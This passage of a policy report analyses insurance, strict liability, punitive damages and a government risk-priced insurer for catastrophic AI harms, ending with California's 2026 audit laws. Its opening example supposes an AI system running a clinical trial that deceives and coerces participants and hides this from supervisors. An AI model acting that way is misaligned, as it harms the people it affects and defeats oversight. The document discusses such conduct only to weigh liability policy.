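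In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is:

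0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This simple version charges the developer the right amount only if a near miss was certain to happen and end up in court. If the chance of that was p, the developer would have expected to pay just p × $2 billion when it decided to deploy the system. To make it face the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $2 billion divided by p:

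| Chance that a near miss leads to an award | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion |

When near misses are rare, the award becomes too large for the developer to pay, which was the original problem. Weil accepts that his approach works badly in that case. In comments on his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. He therefore proposes that courts base damages on precautions that reduce both.

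Compulsory insurance is meant to make developers pay today for the risk of these possible awards. An insurer that saw a 10 per cent chance of paying $20 billion would have to charge at least $2 billion, and would charge less to a developer that persuaded it the danger was lower. The required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes requiring insurance before training as well as before deployment. The earlier requirement matters after the Hugging Face attack because those agents were taking part in an internal test.

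Commercial insurers could not cover awards this large for several developers, so Weil would let a developer insure itself if investors gave it enough spare capital. Those investors might examine the developer less closely than an insurer would. Some American states, including California, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless lawmakers changed this, premiums there would not include the part of the award that represents catastrophic risk.

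Courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually reserve them for malice or recklessness and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation, and the award in the example is 200 times larger. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary so widely that a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least sees how a particular system failed.

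In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects to strict liability itself, arguing that it could leave the people it protects worse off if a steep rise in the cost of insuring against injury outweighs their gain in safety. This argument seems stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, against which few people could buy adequate insurance of their own anyway.

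A related proposal would make frontier developers jointly liable for any damages that one of them could not pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this with the state associations through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. Joint liability would encourage developers to monitor each other, as the second layer of nuclear coverage does. But *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* estimates in its comments that it would raise the amount victims could collect by less than a factor of ten. The proposal's benchmark for damage is the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion.

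### A government insurer that charges for risk

In 2024, Trout instead proposed a government programme for uninsurable risks. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take on the liability for disasters. The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and take the probabilities from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers.

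If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 0.001 per cent, the fee would be $100 million. Halving the chance would cut the fee by $50 million, the full value of the expected harm prevented. No policy limit reduces this saving, because the fee is in effect a tax on danger, which the government collects whether or not it could ever pay the claim. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against existential disasters too.

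Developers would want the experts to underestimate the risk, so the survey pays people for honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Part of each person's reward depends on this score:

ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 40 per cent of people say that a disaster is more likely than one in a thousand, but the group predicted that only 25 per cent would. Each person in that 40 per cent scores ln(40/25), or about +0.47. The 60 per cent who disagreed each score ln(60/75), or about −0.22. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each person expects her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. She therefore does best by answering honestly, provided she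 thinks most other people will too.

Most respondents would be independent experts, and the programme could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk, so Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for people who report it. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on the answers to that question, careful and careless developers with equally large models would pay the same. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for this, since the government calculated them from a plant's maximum power output. He mentions individual fees, so the survey would presumably need questions about each developer, and outside experts would then have to judge safety work they had never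 seen.

The money would go into safety research through quadratic financing, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. In an earlier example, each of five developers would save $2 million from a technique that costs $3 million, but none would pay for it alone. If each contributed $120,000, the project would receive $3 million, including $2.4 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $600,000, the government would add nothing.

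The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who assesses safety | Price that reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, shallow mandate | Many developers and business users | Competing insurers, often roughly | Premium on a limit of about $100 million |
| Narrow, deep mandate | Frontier developers | A mutual or compulsory pool | Premium on $2 billion or more |
| Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance | The developer or its insurer, after a near miss | The insurer beforehand, a jury afterwards | Premium or extra capital to cover possible awards |
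| Joint liability | All frontier developers, after a catastrophe | Developers watch each other | Possible bill for a rival's unpaid damages |
| Layers with a government backstop | Insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers | Insurers, perhaps with government test results | Premium for the first layer, plus any charge for the rest |
| Government insurer | Developers, for each training run | Experts who answer a survey | A fee meant to reflect the full expected harm |

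### Objections and replies

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could ever price an individual developer's risk. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle as well, and that insurers can insist on precautions even when they can't put a price on them. As an earlier section explained, even a rough price based on a developer's size can discourage it from expanding too fast, though such a price doesn't reward care. If experts disagreed about whether the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe was 0.001 or 0.1 per cent, a fee based on surveying them could be $100 million or $10 billion. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but insurers in Weil's own plan would have to try to measure it.

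A government backstop might also subsidise recklessness, which is why Weil opposes the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout answers that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so taxpayers already provide a free backstop, and a formal one could at least charge for it. The precedents only partly support this reply, because the nuclear fees didn't depend on how careful operators were and the terrorism programme charges nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit, but no American accident has cost more than the first layer covers. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds financed by a flat charge, such as the American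 oil spill fund and its tax on each barrel.

Insurers that must cover AI developers would save money if courts and lawmakers limited those developers' liability, so they might lobby for such limits. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that the insurance lobby influenced the changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that lawyers for injured people oppose such limits, and that courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured. The risk of lobbying might be greater with a mutual, because its owners would be some of the world's richest companies and would have their own reasons to want less liability.

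Some critics fear that effective private oversight would stop governments from building their own expertise. Trout takes this seriously but thinks the two can support each other, as when insurers promoted the airbag and then lobbied for a law requiring it. The dismissed nuclear executives are also a good example. The industry's safety body had warned them for some time, but it got results only when it told the board and a public regulator with the power to act.

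The last objection is that a mandate lets insurers decide who may build advanced AI. Weil accepts much of this, and thinks a developer shouldn't deploy a system if it can't persuade its investors or an insurer that the system is safe enough. Trout says that stopping AI development merely because nobody sells insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", which is why he wants a compulsory pool in reserve. But a pool that has to accept every developer can't refuse a dangerous one, so it would have to rely on prices and conditions. The members of a mutual could also set terms that keep new competitors out. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover, which would lower their premiums but wouldn't stop established members from setting the terms.

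### What governments had done by October 2026

California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The final text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It does not require developers to hire one, or anyone to buy insurance. An organisation may charge the company it assesses, but may not agree to pay that depends on the result. An insurer that assessed its own applicants might struggle to meet this condition, because it collects premiums only from those it accepts.

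The law could still affect premiums through the courts. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have made it harder for victims to win, so insurers would have had reason to give certified developers a discount even if certification made their models no safer. Weil and Arnold had warned California against such legal protections in 2025, partly because premiums would stop tracking risk. Lawmakers dropped the presumption, and under the final text an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

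The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a state registry of auditors, according to a news report by Ramos. An underwriter in another state could use it to check whether an applicant's auditor is registered. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up audits, in SB 315.

Some industry officials have called for the federal government to provide a liability backstop, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and not enforceable in court. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

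David Sacks suggested that insurers could give the accord some force by denying cover to directors. But denying cover would take effect only after something went wrong and someone sued the directors, and it would leave less insurance money for the plaintiffs if they won. An insurer could act earlier by asking to see the external auditor's report before renewing the directors' policy, and charging more if the report was bad.
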